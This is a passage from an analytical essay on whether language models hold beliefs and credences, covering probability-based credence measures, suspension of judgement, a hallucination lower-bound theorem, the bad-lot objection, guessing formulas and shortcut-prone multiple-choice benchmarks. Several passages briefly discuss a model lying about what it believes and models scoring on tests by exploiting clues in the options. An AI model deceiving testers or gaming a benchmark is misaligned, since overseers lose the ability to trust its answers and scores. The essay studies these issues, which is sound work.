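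### What training for truthfulness changes

Few people use a purely pretrained model. Companies train their chatbots further, often by having people rate replies and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind that score well. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the ratings reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and the states can become beliefs. They think this could also happen if a model were connected to the world through something like a camera, or pretrained on text chosen for being true. Text that merely happened to be true would not give the states this function.

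They raise the obvious worry that raters reward answers they *think* are true. A rater who can't judge a medical answer may prefer the one that sounds right. If training favoured an internal state because it led to answers that sounded right, the standard for that state is whether the answer sounds right, rather than whether it is true. The worry is smaller in mathematics, where software can check an answer against a key. A chatbot might therefore have beliefs about algebra but something less than beliefs about subjects its raters understood poorly.

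Truthfulness also explains why a model should be coherent. A pretrained model learns from text that contains many contradictions, unlike people, who learn from a world that contains none, and it may imitate that text well by contradicting itself. If its beliefs are supposed to be true, contradictory beliefs are a fault because at least one of them must be false.

For credences, Hofweber and colleagues rely on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. The score for a set of credences is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), and a lower score is better. Credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain score 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are closer to the truth either way. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws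 of probability, there are others that obey them and score better in every possible case. The betting argument reaches a similar conclusion from guaranteed losses of money, but Joyce's proof assumes only the aim of being accurate, without bets or preferences.

It is hard to tell how well a real chatbot meets this norm. When it contradicts itself, it may be failing to state the truth or succeeding at its earlier task of matching incoherent text. In a companion study, Hase, Hofweber and others trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The incoherence of the model's probabilities tracked that of the text. Hofweber and colleagues take this as a sign that rational norms have some effect on models, but a model that only imitated its training text would show the same pattern.

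### Turning token probabilities into a credence

Hofweber and colleagues arrive at their measure of credence in three steps. They begin with the probability that the model continues "Is it the case that p?" with "yes". This is too low, because the model might agree with "yeah" or "I couldn't agree more". So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, which gives as(p). This is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question. They therefore add up the ways of dissenting as well, ds(p), and take assent as a share of the two:

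cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, other ways of agreeing 0.04, all ways of disagreeing 0.06, and evasions the remaining 0.40. The first step gives 0.50, the second gives 0.54, and the full formula gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90.

The last step turns belief into a choice between two answers. It rescales the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the same way that a tester rescales those of listed options. A second model might put 0.009 on assent, 0.001 on dissent and 0.99 on evasions. Its credence would also be 0.90, although it would almost never answer the question. Some evasions may reflect a company's rules about what the model can discuss, and it makes sense to leave these out. Others may be "I don't know", which is the recommended reply under the Belief view when evidence is lacking. The formula discards both kinds, so its result can't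 reflect abstention.

Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it for a related reason. "Perhaps", "probably" and "unsure" express attitudes to the proposition just as "yes" and "no" do, so the argument for counting "yes" and "no" while ignoring "triangle" applies to them too. But counting them doesn't obviously help, because nobody has a rule for combining a probability of 0.70 on "yes" with one of 0.12 on "probably".

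Hofweber and colleagues exclude some of these replies because they read "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p plus a comment on the speaker's confidence. They want to measure credence separately so that a tester can check the comment against it. This works for "I am quite sure", but "I don't know" contains no assertion to separate from the comment.

Keeling and Street note that models can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and it's unclear which should count as the model's credence. The probabilities also depend on *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens them before the software picks a token. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between any two tokens. If "yes" and "no" were the only ways to assent and dissent, odds of 9 to 1 would become 81 to 1, and a credence of 0.90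 would become about 0.99. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, as the least arbitrary choice.

The measure fails for a model able to lie because it captures only what Hofweber and colleagues call "revealed belief". If a model was nearly certain of p but lied about it, it would put most of its probability on "no", and the measure would assign it a credence in p near 0. To detect the lie, a tester would need a way to identify the model's beliefs that doesn't rely on what it writes. Hofweber and colleagues leave open whether that is possible. Herrmann and Levinstein's search for internal states is partly an attempt to find such a method.

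### Responding to evidence

A tester also can't infer from a credence of 0.90 how the model would respond to new evidence. Suppose one observer has seen a coin land heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and another has seen heads in 700 of 1,000. Both put the chance of heads at 0.70. Then each sees ten tails in a row. If they go by the frequencies they have observed, the first should drop to 7/20 = 0.35 and the second only to 700/1,010, or about 0.69.

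*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested whether language models that make the same prediction also respond the same way to new evidence. The experimenters set up beliefs in several ways, such as showing a model a series of outcomes, giving it a summary, telling it a rate, or altering its internal activity directly. They then showed all the models the same new observations. Models that had started from the same prediction could respond differently, and the paper concludes that a model's current answer is only half the test of a belief.

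In 2024, Hofweber and colleagues doubted that norms for updating beliefs applied to language models. Humans get evidence by perceiving the world or talking to others, but they were unsure what would count as evidence for a model. Retraining may change a model's beliefs, but they regarded that as something done to the model from outside rather than its own response to reasons.

If models couldn't respond to evidence, that might show that they have no beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that anyone who believes something is obliged to revise that belief in the face of strong counter-evidence, and that nobody can be obliged to do what they are unable to do. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models revise their beliefs within a conversation, because they adapt to the prompt even though training is over. Models lose these changes when the conversation ends, but people forget things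 too. This answer seems right, and it is stronger for the models of 2026, which often work as agents with tools. When an agent runs a test, reads the error message and corrects its code, it is hard to say what more it would need for the message to count as evidence.

### Opening a question and leaving it open

Hofweber and colleagues' measure requires a tester to supply the proposition. But a model asked "When was it founded?" has to generate the answer, 1931, itself, and it can also leave the question unanswered.

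In *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude*, Jane Friedman (2024) argues that suspending judgement is an attitude in its own right, and that its object is a question. Part of her case is grammatical, since we say that people believe *that* mushrooms grow on trees but suspend judgement about *whether* they do. She also argues that someone who has never heard of sulphur can't have any attitude to the proposition that the earth's core is made of sulphur, but can still understand the question of what the core is made of and suspend judgement about it. So suspending judgement can't consist in taking an attitude to each possible answer.

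A model that declines to choose among four listed years withholds belief from only those four propositions. If it suspends judgement on a free-form version of the question, it also allows for answers it has not thought of, and perhaps could not think of. Bringing new possibilities to mind is part of forming beliefs well, and a tester who lists the options does that part for the model.

Suspending judgement also takes more than having no belief. Friedman says that a person is in the *null state* with respect to questions they have never considered. To suspend judgement, the person has to open the question. Typically they think about what it means, search their memory, find no answer and add it to a mental list of things to find out. In *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), Friedman claimed that people suspend judgement about a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. In the later paper,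 Friedman clarifies that this inquiring attitude need not involve any activity, since someone can be curious about a question for a lifetime and never look it up.

Matthew McGrath objects that people can suspend judgement without any interest in the answer. For example, a manager who must decide whether to fire someone might expect better evidence next week and, to avoid prejudging the case, stop being curious about it until then. McGrath thinks the manager is still suspending judgement. Friedman replies that someone who had lost all interest would be back in the null state, though she admits that intuition alone doesn't settle the matter.

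The disagreement affects when a model's "I don't know" could express suspended judgement. On Friedman's account, it would do so only if the model had some interest in the answer. A tester might look for that interest by checking whether the model uses a search tool when it has one. On McGrath's account, it could be enough that the model holds back because its evidence is poor. This weaker condition is enough for the Belief view, since the state of the evidence makes suspending judgement rational. Neither account covers the copyright refusals that ffrench-Constant and colleagues encountered, because those didn't depend on whether the model knew the answer.

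An open question also leaves the model to decide exactly which question to answer. The institution may have opened in 1931 and received a royal charter in 1936. In that case, "When was it founded?" could refer to either event, and a careful model would distinguish the two or ask the user which one they meant.

It also has to decide how specific to be. Its credence is 0.30 in 1931, at least 0.45 in "the 1930s" and at least 0.60 in "between 1929 and 1941". The vaguer answers are more likely to be true but less informative, and the choice between them depends on what the answer is for, which the evidence doesn't settle. Someone writing a paragraph of local history may be happy with "probably the 1930s", but someone engraving a plaque needs the year.

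## Whether generating an answer is a kind of selection

A model that writes "1931" has, in a sense, chosen it from every string it could have written, including "1936", "probably the 1930s", "I don't know" and many meaningless strings. If so, a free-form question is a multiple-choice question with a very long list of options, and the Belief view may be only the Choice view applied to answers.

The description is true but explains little by itself. Given the model's credences, 1931 is a better answer than 1936 on the Choice view, but that view doesn't settle whether 0.30 was a reasonable credence in 1931. Reducing one view to the other requires a closer link between producing answers and sorting them.

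### Using a model to classify answers

The strongest formal link comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E, and count "I don't know" as valid. They also assume that the training text contains no errors, which favours the model.

They then compare two tasks. In generation, the model writes a text according to its probabilities, and err is the probability that the text is an error. In classification, the task is to say whether a given text is valid. Half of the test texts come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors drawn evenly from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier here. One reads off the probability that it gives to the text and accepts the text as valid if that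 probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of test texts that this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv, for "is it valid". The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures a weak kind of miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training source. A second version of the theorem covers models that answer questions. It differs only in replacing |V| with the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| with the smallest number of errors for any question.

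The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately.

- *It accepts an error.* Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting one adds that much to err_iiv. But the classifier accepted it because the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much.
- *It rejects a valid text.* Suppose the rejected valid texts make up a share m of the training source. They add m/2 to err_iiv. The model must also put a total probability of about m on texts below the threshold, give or take δ. Little of this can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

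We can check the theorem with a model that has no information about someone's birthday, cannot abstain, and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. Since δ is 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 0.9973. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.9973.

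Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, which left out questions and abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The result does not depend on forgetting, and would hold even for a model that memorised every fact it saw only once. These one-off facts matter because of an estimator due to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is close to the probability that the next item will be new. So if a fifth of the sample consists of one-offs, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. For these, the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes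 hallucinations* treats the correct date as if it were drawn after training, which changes nothing because the model had no information about it. Whatever the classifier accepts or rejects, it is then wrong half the time on average, and the theorem doubles this error rate.

The exact bound also has correction terms. If s is the share of the N training examples that are one-offs, then with a probability of at least 99%,

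err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion training examples, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the corrections subtract about one percentage point from the 20%. With a million examples, they subtract about 12 points, leaving less than 8%. With plenty of data, the bound is nearly the best possible, because a model that memorised every fact it saw and guessed evenly about the rest would have an error rate very close to s.

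The theorem holds for any model, but its bound is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small. If the model's total probability above the threshold were too high or too low, rescaling it would improve the model's predictions, so training has usually removed the gap. Later training doesn't necessarily keep δ small. If the training text always gives a date but the model always says "I don't know", the model makes no errors, δ is 1, and the bound falls below zero. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have only been through pretraining. The paper also reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error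 rate for the chatbots that most people use. Kalai and colleagues attribute those chatbots' errors partly to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

This escape isn't available when the options are listed. If every question has exactly one right answer among C options and the model can't abstain, the bound loses its δ term and becomes 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest classification error that any model of the same design could reach with any threshold. With four options the multiplier is 1.5, so a design that can't get its classification error below 20% must answer at least 30% of the questions wrongly. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the two-option case with an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. To finish a sentence about a woman, or a man, who was "completely out of...", the model uses only the words "out of". It therefore gives "her mind" the same probability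 in both cases, and likewise "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time.

The theorem shows that a calibrated model can't produce valid answers reliably if its probabilities sort valid from invalid answers badly. It doesn't show that a calibrated model will produce valid answers reliably if its probabilities sort them well. Suppose a tester asks a perfectly calibrated model many founding-year questions about the twentieth century, and on each the model has the same credences as before: 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for its top four years, with 0.40 spread evenly over the other 96. The classifier accepts the top four years and is wrong about 22% of the time. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 42%, but a model that samples its answers from these credences would be wrong 87% of the time, far more often than the classifier.

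*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes generation as implicitly answering "Is this valid?" about each candidate response. The classification is implicit in that a mathematician builds the classifier from the model's probabilities, using a threshold that depends on the number of possible errors. When a model answers a question, software picks one token after another without comparing the finished answer with the threshold or with other finished answers.

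### Picking, checking and producing

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare three tasks by asking whether a perfect solver of one could also do the others. The first task is to pick the right answer from a list that contains it. The second is to judge whether a single given answer is right. The third is to produce a right answer from the question alone.

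A perfect checker can always replace a picker by checking each option in turn. But a picker can't check answers one at a time, because it works only when one of its options is right. If "1936" were the only option, the picker would have to choose it, even if it were wrong.

Producing is harder than checking when there is only one right answer. A perfect producer can check an answer by producing its own and comparing the two, though it may need help recognising the same answer in different words. To produce an answer, a checker may have to try possible strings until one passes, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Chandak and colleagues make this part of the ordering conditional on P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

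Producing a right answer is easier when there are many of them. If one string in ten is right, a checker that tries strings at random needs about ten attempts on average. Some answers are even easier to produce than to check. For example, drawing one graph (a network of points and lines) with three lines and another with four produces two graphs with different structures. Deciding whether two large graphs with the same number of lines have the same structure can take much more work. Chandak and colleagues call this problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, but nobody had proved it was NP-hard when they wrote.

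These exceptions don't contradict Kalai and colleagues' theorem. A model that answers "seven" whenever it is asked for an odd number is always right, even if it can't classify any other number. The theorem's correction terms allow for this. A range such as 1 to 1,000 has as many odd numbers as even ones, so |V|/|E| is 1. δ is also large, because the model ignores all the other odd numbers in its training text. The theorem limits models that reproduce the full variety of valid text, and answering one question doesn't require that variety.

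The gap between picking and producing also depends on the list of candidates being incomplete. Suppose a perfect picker has all 100 years of the twentieth century, exactly one of which is right. It can find that year through a knockout tournament, comparing two years at a time. When neither is right its choice is arbitrary, but the right year wins every comparison, so it wins the tournament after 99 comparisons. The picker can also check a year by comparing it with the 99 others, since a wrong year will lose to the right one. With a complete list, picking, checking and producing are therefore nearly equivalent, and producing an answer is a kind of selection.

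But complete lists are rarely practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens, and a model has to reach a good answer while examining almost none of them. Starting with a set of options, as the Choice view does, assumes this step is already done. In Chandak and colleagues' own tests, models were much better at picking an answer than at checking or producing one, which were about equally hard.

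### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science met the problem of incomplete lists in a common form of reasoning called *inference to the best explanation*. Someone comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables, and concludes that there has been a burglary because this explains the evidence better than anything else they can think of. In 1989, van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry*, objected that the best available explanation might be the best of a bad lot. The argument has four premises:

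1. We choose the best explanation from those that someone has thought of.
2. To believe an explanation is, at least, to consider it more likely true than false.
3. The best candidate can be more likely true than false only if the truth is more likely than not to be among the candidates.
4. Ranking the candidates against one another doesn't show that the truth is among them.

So ranking explanations can't by itself justify believing the top-ranked one. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, adds that the argument works even if the best of all possible explanations is always true. People choose from the explanations they have come up with, so they need a further premise to connect the best of those to the best possible one.

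The third premise is arithmetic. The four years in the founding-year example have a total credence of 0.60, so no ranking of them can justify a credence above 0.60 in any one. A good lot is also not enough to make the chosen answer probable. The correct year is probably among these four, but 1931 is still more likely to be wrong than right.

On a multiple-choice exam, the tester promises that one option is correct, so the model may raise its credence in 1931 from 0.30 to 0.50. A free-form question comes with no such promise. A model that generates four candidate years, compares them and reports the best one with a confidence of 0.50 has treated its own list as if it were guaranteed to contain the correct year. The same goes for a program that samples 64 answers and keeps the best.

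Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, argued in 2006 that the history of science gives us reason to expect bad lots. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they had when the evidence equally supported another that nobody had yet conceived and that later scientists accepted. He calls these theories *unconceived alternatives*. Van Fraassen's argument relies only on the possibility that the truth is missing from the lot, and Stanford's adds historical evidence to it.

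Most replies dispute the fourth premise or its importance. Peter Lipton, probably the best-known defender of inference to the best explanation, made two such replies, and Dellsén rejects both in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*. Lipton first proposed comparing a hypothesis with its own negation. One of the two must be true, so the lot can't be bad. Dellsén responds with the burglary example. "There was no burglary" doesn't explain the broken lock, so the burglary hypothesis wins automatically. But any other story that explains the lock, however silly, would also beat its own negation.

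Lipton's second reply is that if scientists rank theories reliably, they must also tend to think of true ones. Scientists rank new theories with the help of background theories, which they accepted earlier by ranking the candidates they had then. If the rankings are reliable, the background theories must be mostly true, so the earlier sets of candidates must usually have included a true theory.

This reply has some appeal for language models, because a model uses the same probabilities to write an answer and to score a list of options. But Chandak and colleagues found that models that pick the right option often fail to produce it when nobody lists it, which shouldn't happen if ranking well guaranteed good candidates. A defender of Lipton could say that those models were exploiting clues in the options rather than ranking them reliably. That may be true of some questions, but it would also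 mean that a good score on a list is weak evidence of the kind of ranking Lipton needs.

Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that the objection would threaten every form of inference or none. A valid deduction from false premises can lead to a false conclusion, but that isn't a flaw in deduction. Likewise, supplying good candidates isn't part of inference to the best explanation. This seems right about the form of the inference, but a reasoner who wants to know what to believe still needs grounds for thinking that the truth is among the candidates, just as someone who deduces a conclusion needs grounds for the premises.

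*There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) builds this requirement into the rule. A person may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about the full set of easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. This version removes the problem of a bad lot, but much of the work of forming a justified belief now happens before the person selects an explanation.

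A simpler repair is to add "none of these" to the list, so that the list always contains a correct answer. The model's credence in "none of these" is then 0.40, against 0.30 for 1931. If a right answer earns one point, the model should now pick "none of these" under the Choice view, even though none of its credences have changed and the answer is useless to anyone who asked for the founding year.

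The repair also works better for years than for explanations. The 0.40 is a sum of credences in particular years, such as 1927 and 1944. "Something other than a burglary" can't be broken down this way unless someone can list the other possibilities. It also doesn't determine how likely a broken lock would be if it were true, so there is no obvious way to update its probability on new evidence.

### Answers as gambles

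"None of these" is the most probable option on that list, but it gives very little information. Some philosophers think that answering rationally always involves deciding how to balance being right against being informative. If so, selection matters more to belief than the bad-lot argument suggests.

Isaac Levi developed the idea in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). An inquirer starts with a *partition*, a set of possible answers of which exactly one is true. They may accept one of these or leave several open, as in "1931 or 1936". Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, reduce Levi's score for an answer to

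P(answer) − q × k/n

where n is the number of possibilities in the partition, k is the number that the answer leaves open, and q is a boldness setting between 0 and 1. Each possibility left open adds its probability and costs q/n, so the best answer keeps the possibilities whose probability is above q/n and rejects those below it.

Dorst and Mandelkern use the example of Latif, who must choose between four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. On Levi's formula with q = 0.4, an inquirer keeps every school above 0.10, which is all four. With q = 0.6, the cut-off is 0.15 and NYU drops out. At the maximum, q = 1, the cut-off is 0.25 and the answer is "Yale or Harvard", which scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, compared with 0.13 for "Yale" alone. Evidence doesn't fix the value of q, which van Fraassen describes as "entirely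 up to the agent".

Dorst and Mandelkern propose a different score,

P(answer) × J^Q

where Q is the share of possibilities that the answer rules out, and J is a number of at least 1 that expresses how much the guesser values informativeness. "Yale" rules out three of four schools, so Q is 0.75. The table shows how the best guess changes with J.

| Guess | Probability | Score at J = 2 | Score at J = 5 | Score at J = 12 |
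|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |

The best guess narrows at J = 1.67, 2.80 and 10.25. It is never "Harvard" or "Yale or Stanford" at any value of J, because replacing a less likely school with a more likely one raises the probability and rules out just as much. This fits how people guess, since "Yale" is a natural guess and "not Yale" is a strange one, even though "not Yale" is probably right.

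Dorst and Mandelkern prefer their formula to Levi's partly because of how it ranks guesses that aren't the best. If the question is only whether Latif will go to Yale, Levi's score for "yes" is 0.38 − q/2, which is negative when q is above 0.76. A contradiction such as "he will and he won't" scores 0, so it would then count as the better guess. With Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, a contradiction also scores 0, but every other guess scores more.

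Dorst and Mandelkern's formula behaves oddly when the partition is large. If the possible founding years are the 100 years of a century, "1931" rules out 99% of them and "1931 or 1936" rules out 98%. The first beats the second only if J is above 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, yet "1931" is an ordinary guess. It is hard to see such a number as a measure of how much someone values informativeness, though it doesn't contradict their account, which allows J to take any value from 1 up. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues on other grounds that the formula violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and offers an alternative.

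The philosopher Ben Holguín proposes that a person's beliefs about a question are whatever follows from their best guess at it. Dorst and Mandelkern find this promising, and it would make believing a kind of selecting. But the proposal covers only a weak sense of "believe", in which people can believe that Latif will go to Yale while thinking that he probably won't. Both formulas also take the probabilities as given, so the model can maximise its score even if its credence in Yale should have been 0.10.

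One could reply that a model selects its credences too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes how philosophers assign utilities to beliefs and evaluate those beliefs with the rules of decision theory, and *Guesswork* (2026) ties degrees of belief to all-or-nothing guesses. Joyce's proof that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate belongs to the same tradition. These arguments do bring the two views closer, since they derive norms for belief from a rule about choosing well.

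We can't derive every norm that the Belief view needs from the aim of maximising expected accuracy. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in Spain, and we measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth. By the model's own credences, keeping 0.99 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99², or about 0.01, while switching to 0.01 has an expected inaccuracy of about 0.97. A model with that aim would therefore keep the absurd credence. We can criticise the credence by pointing to the evidence about Paris, but then we are applying the Belief view directly.

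### Who supplies the possible answers

Levi's inquirer and Dorst and Mandelkern's guesser both begin with a partition, and changing it can change the best answer even when every credence stays the same. Suppose the boldest inquirer on Levi's scale (q = 1) considers the founding year. If the partition consists of 100 separate years, the cut-off is 0.01, and the inquirer answers "1931, 1936, 1929 or 1941". If it consists of those four years and "another year", the cut-off is 0.20, and the inquirer keeps only 1931 and "another year". The inquirer now rejects 1936, 1929 and 1941, but no longer rules out the other 96 years.

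Asking a yes-or-no question can also change which guess is reasonable. A model can reasonably guess 1931 when asked which year the institution was founded, but should guess no when asked whether it was founded in 1931, since its credence that it was not is 0.70. Dorst and Mandelkern accept this and conclude that a guess is always relative to a question. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) treats the two guesses as a real conflict, because it also seems rational to want one's guesses to agree when an answer to one question settles the other.

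When a tester lists options, the tester chooses the partition. A free-form question may supply one through its wording, as "what year?" does, but often it doesn't. Suppose someone asks a model why an institution closed, and the model generates two possible causes, a lack of money and a merger. If it assigns the first a higher probability and gives that answer, it has chosen well from the answers it considered, even if the real cause was a fire. How confident it should be depends on how well it searched for other causes, and comparing the two it found doesn't show that.

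## What accuracy on multiple-choice questions measures

If a tester lists 1931, 1936, 1929 and 1941 as possible founding years, a model with no information about the institution will pick the right one a quarter of the time. A model that can rule out two wrong years will be right half the time. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these correct guesses from answers the model has learned. On a four-option exam, a model that has learned 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70% on average. A model that has learned only 40% but can always narrow the others down to two options gets the same average score, since 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%. Without the options, these models would score about 60% and 40%.

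Many of the best-known exams for language models are multiple choice. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, including some from human professional exams, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten options. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and its "Diamond" subset keeps the 198 with the most reliable answers. Current models have little room left to improve on these tests. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and 88.7% on GPQA in September 2026, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The strongest models probably score higher. Most of the scores below come from older or smaller models and matter mainly as evidence about the multiple-choice format.

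### Picking the right option without the question

In results published in July 2025, Chandak and colleagues measured how much the options alone reveal about the right answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had a training set, they used that. Otherwise they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half.

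| Test | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (how a described scene continues) | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate questions in 285 fields) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

TruthfulQA v2 and GoldenSwag were both attempts to fix earlier tests. TruthfulQA v2 gives each question only one right and one wrong answer, because other researchers had shown that picking the odd one out earned a high score on the original. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. When models see only the options, untrained ones do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro may have become easier to exploit because GPT-4 Turbo wrote its extra wrong options, whose style may differ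 from that of the right answers.

Some clues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands reversibly at constant temperature. Nine of the options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the tenth, which is correct, is 0 with no unit. On the Choice view, a model that picks the 0 because it looks different has chosen well, since that option is most likely to earn the point. The model may have good grounds for a belief about what the answer key contains, but it has none for a belief about entropy.

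The experiment shows that the right and wrong options in these tests differ enough for a small program to tell many of them apart. The options differ at least as much as the program's accuracies indicate, because a better program might find more patterns. A score above chance on one of these tests therefore isn't enough to show that a model can answer the questions.

Models may not use these clues when they can read the question. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone after training on many examples from the same test with the answers marked. Before that training, it scored only 23%. And a model that could exploit a clue may not need to if it can work out the answer.

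*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recommends a more direct check, using pairs of questions with the same options but different answers. For example, a tester asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, then asks what increases moisture, and offers "the sun" and "rain" as the options both times. A model that ignores the question gives the same answer both times and gets exactly one right. Balepur and Rudinger used such pairs of commonsense questions in 2024 and found that clues in the options did not explain the high rank of any model they tested.

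### What stronger models do with the options

Strong models can do well from the options alone without any special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, hid the questions from 12 models, and GPT-5 still got 56% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. They then studied 180 passages of reasoning that three of the models wrote before choosing. Some of it was superficial, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, discarded false options or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed a question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as soft evidence because it may not reflect how a model reached its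 answer, though it passed the three checks they ran.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) uses this result to argue that researchers have overestimated the problem. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question was about recycling and answer that. The paper counts only the first as a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, the share of questions that looked open to shortcuts fell from 83% to 6% after excluding cases where the model had inferred the real question.

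This correction may go too far. A model that had memorised a question during training could also reconstruct it from the options, and the same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online. Even when a model infers the question without having memorised it, it uses information that a free-form question wouldn't provide.

It is hard to rid a test of guessable questions, because a different model may be able to guess the ones that remain. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tried this with a Ukrainian exam for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options of 11,990 four-option questions, in eight random orders each, and every question it got right at least five times was removed. On the remaining 8,128, again without the questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Many of the options are complete statements of law, and the wrong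 ones often contain phrases that no statute would use. One question is about what a child under 14 may do alone. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Civil Code could recognise the real phrase without reading the question.

So some of GPT-5.6's success may reflect knowledge of the law, but the exam would still overstate its ability to apply that knowledge to a question. Ovcharov found no such leak in LEXam, another law exam. Its options have the form "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question, so they contain nothing to recognise without it.

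Eltahir and colleagues tried to measure how much models gain by eliminating weak options when they do see the question. They took groups of questions about the same passage or topic, pooled all the options into one list, and asked the model to match each question to an answer, using each option at most once. For five questions with four options each, pooling lowers the chance of guessing every answer correctly from about 1 in 1,000 ((1/4)⁵) to about 1 in 1.9 million (15!/20!). They define a model's *elimination credit* as the accuracy it loses when the options are pooled.

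On QuALITY, which tests the reading of long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% on the ordinary exam to 92.3% with a pooled list of answers, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The length of the list didn't cause the drop, because every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary exam when the pool was filled with answers from unrelated groups instead of the original wrong options. Ordinary multiple choice therefore inflates the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, at least on this test. But a pooled list still contains the right answer, so a model only has to recognise it.

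### Grading free-form answers against a reference

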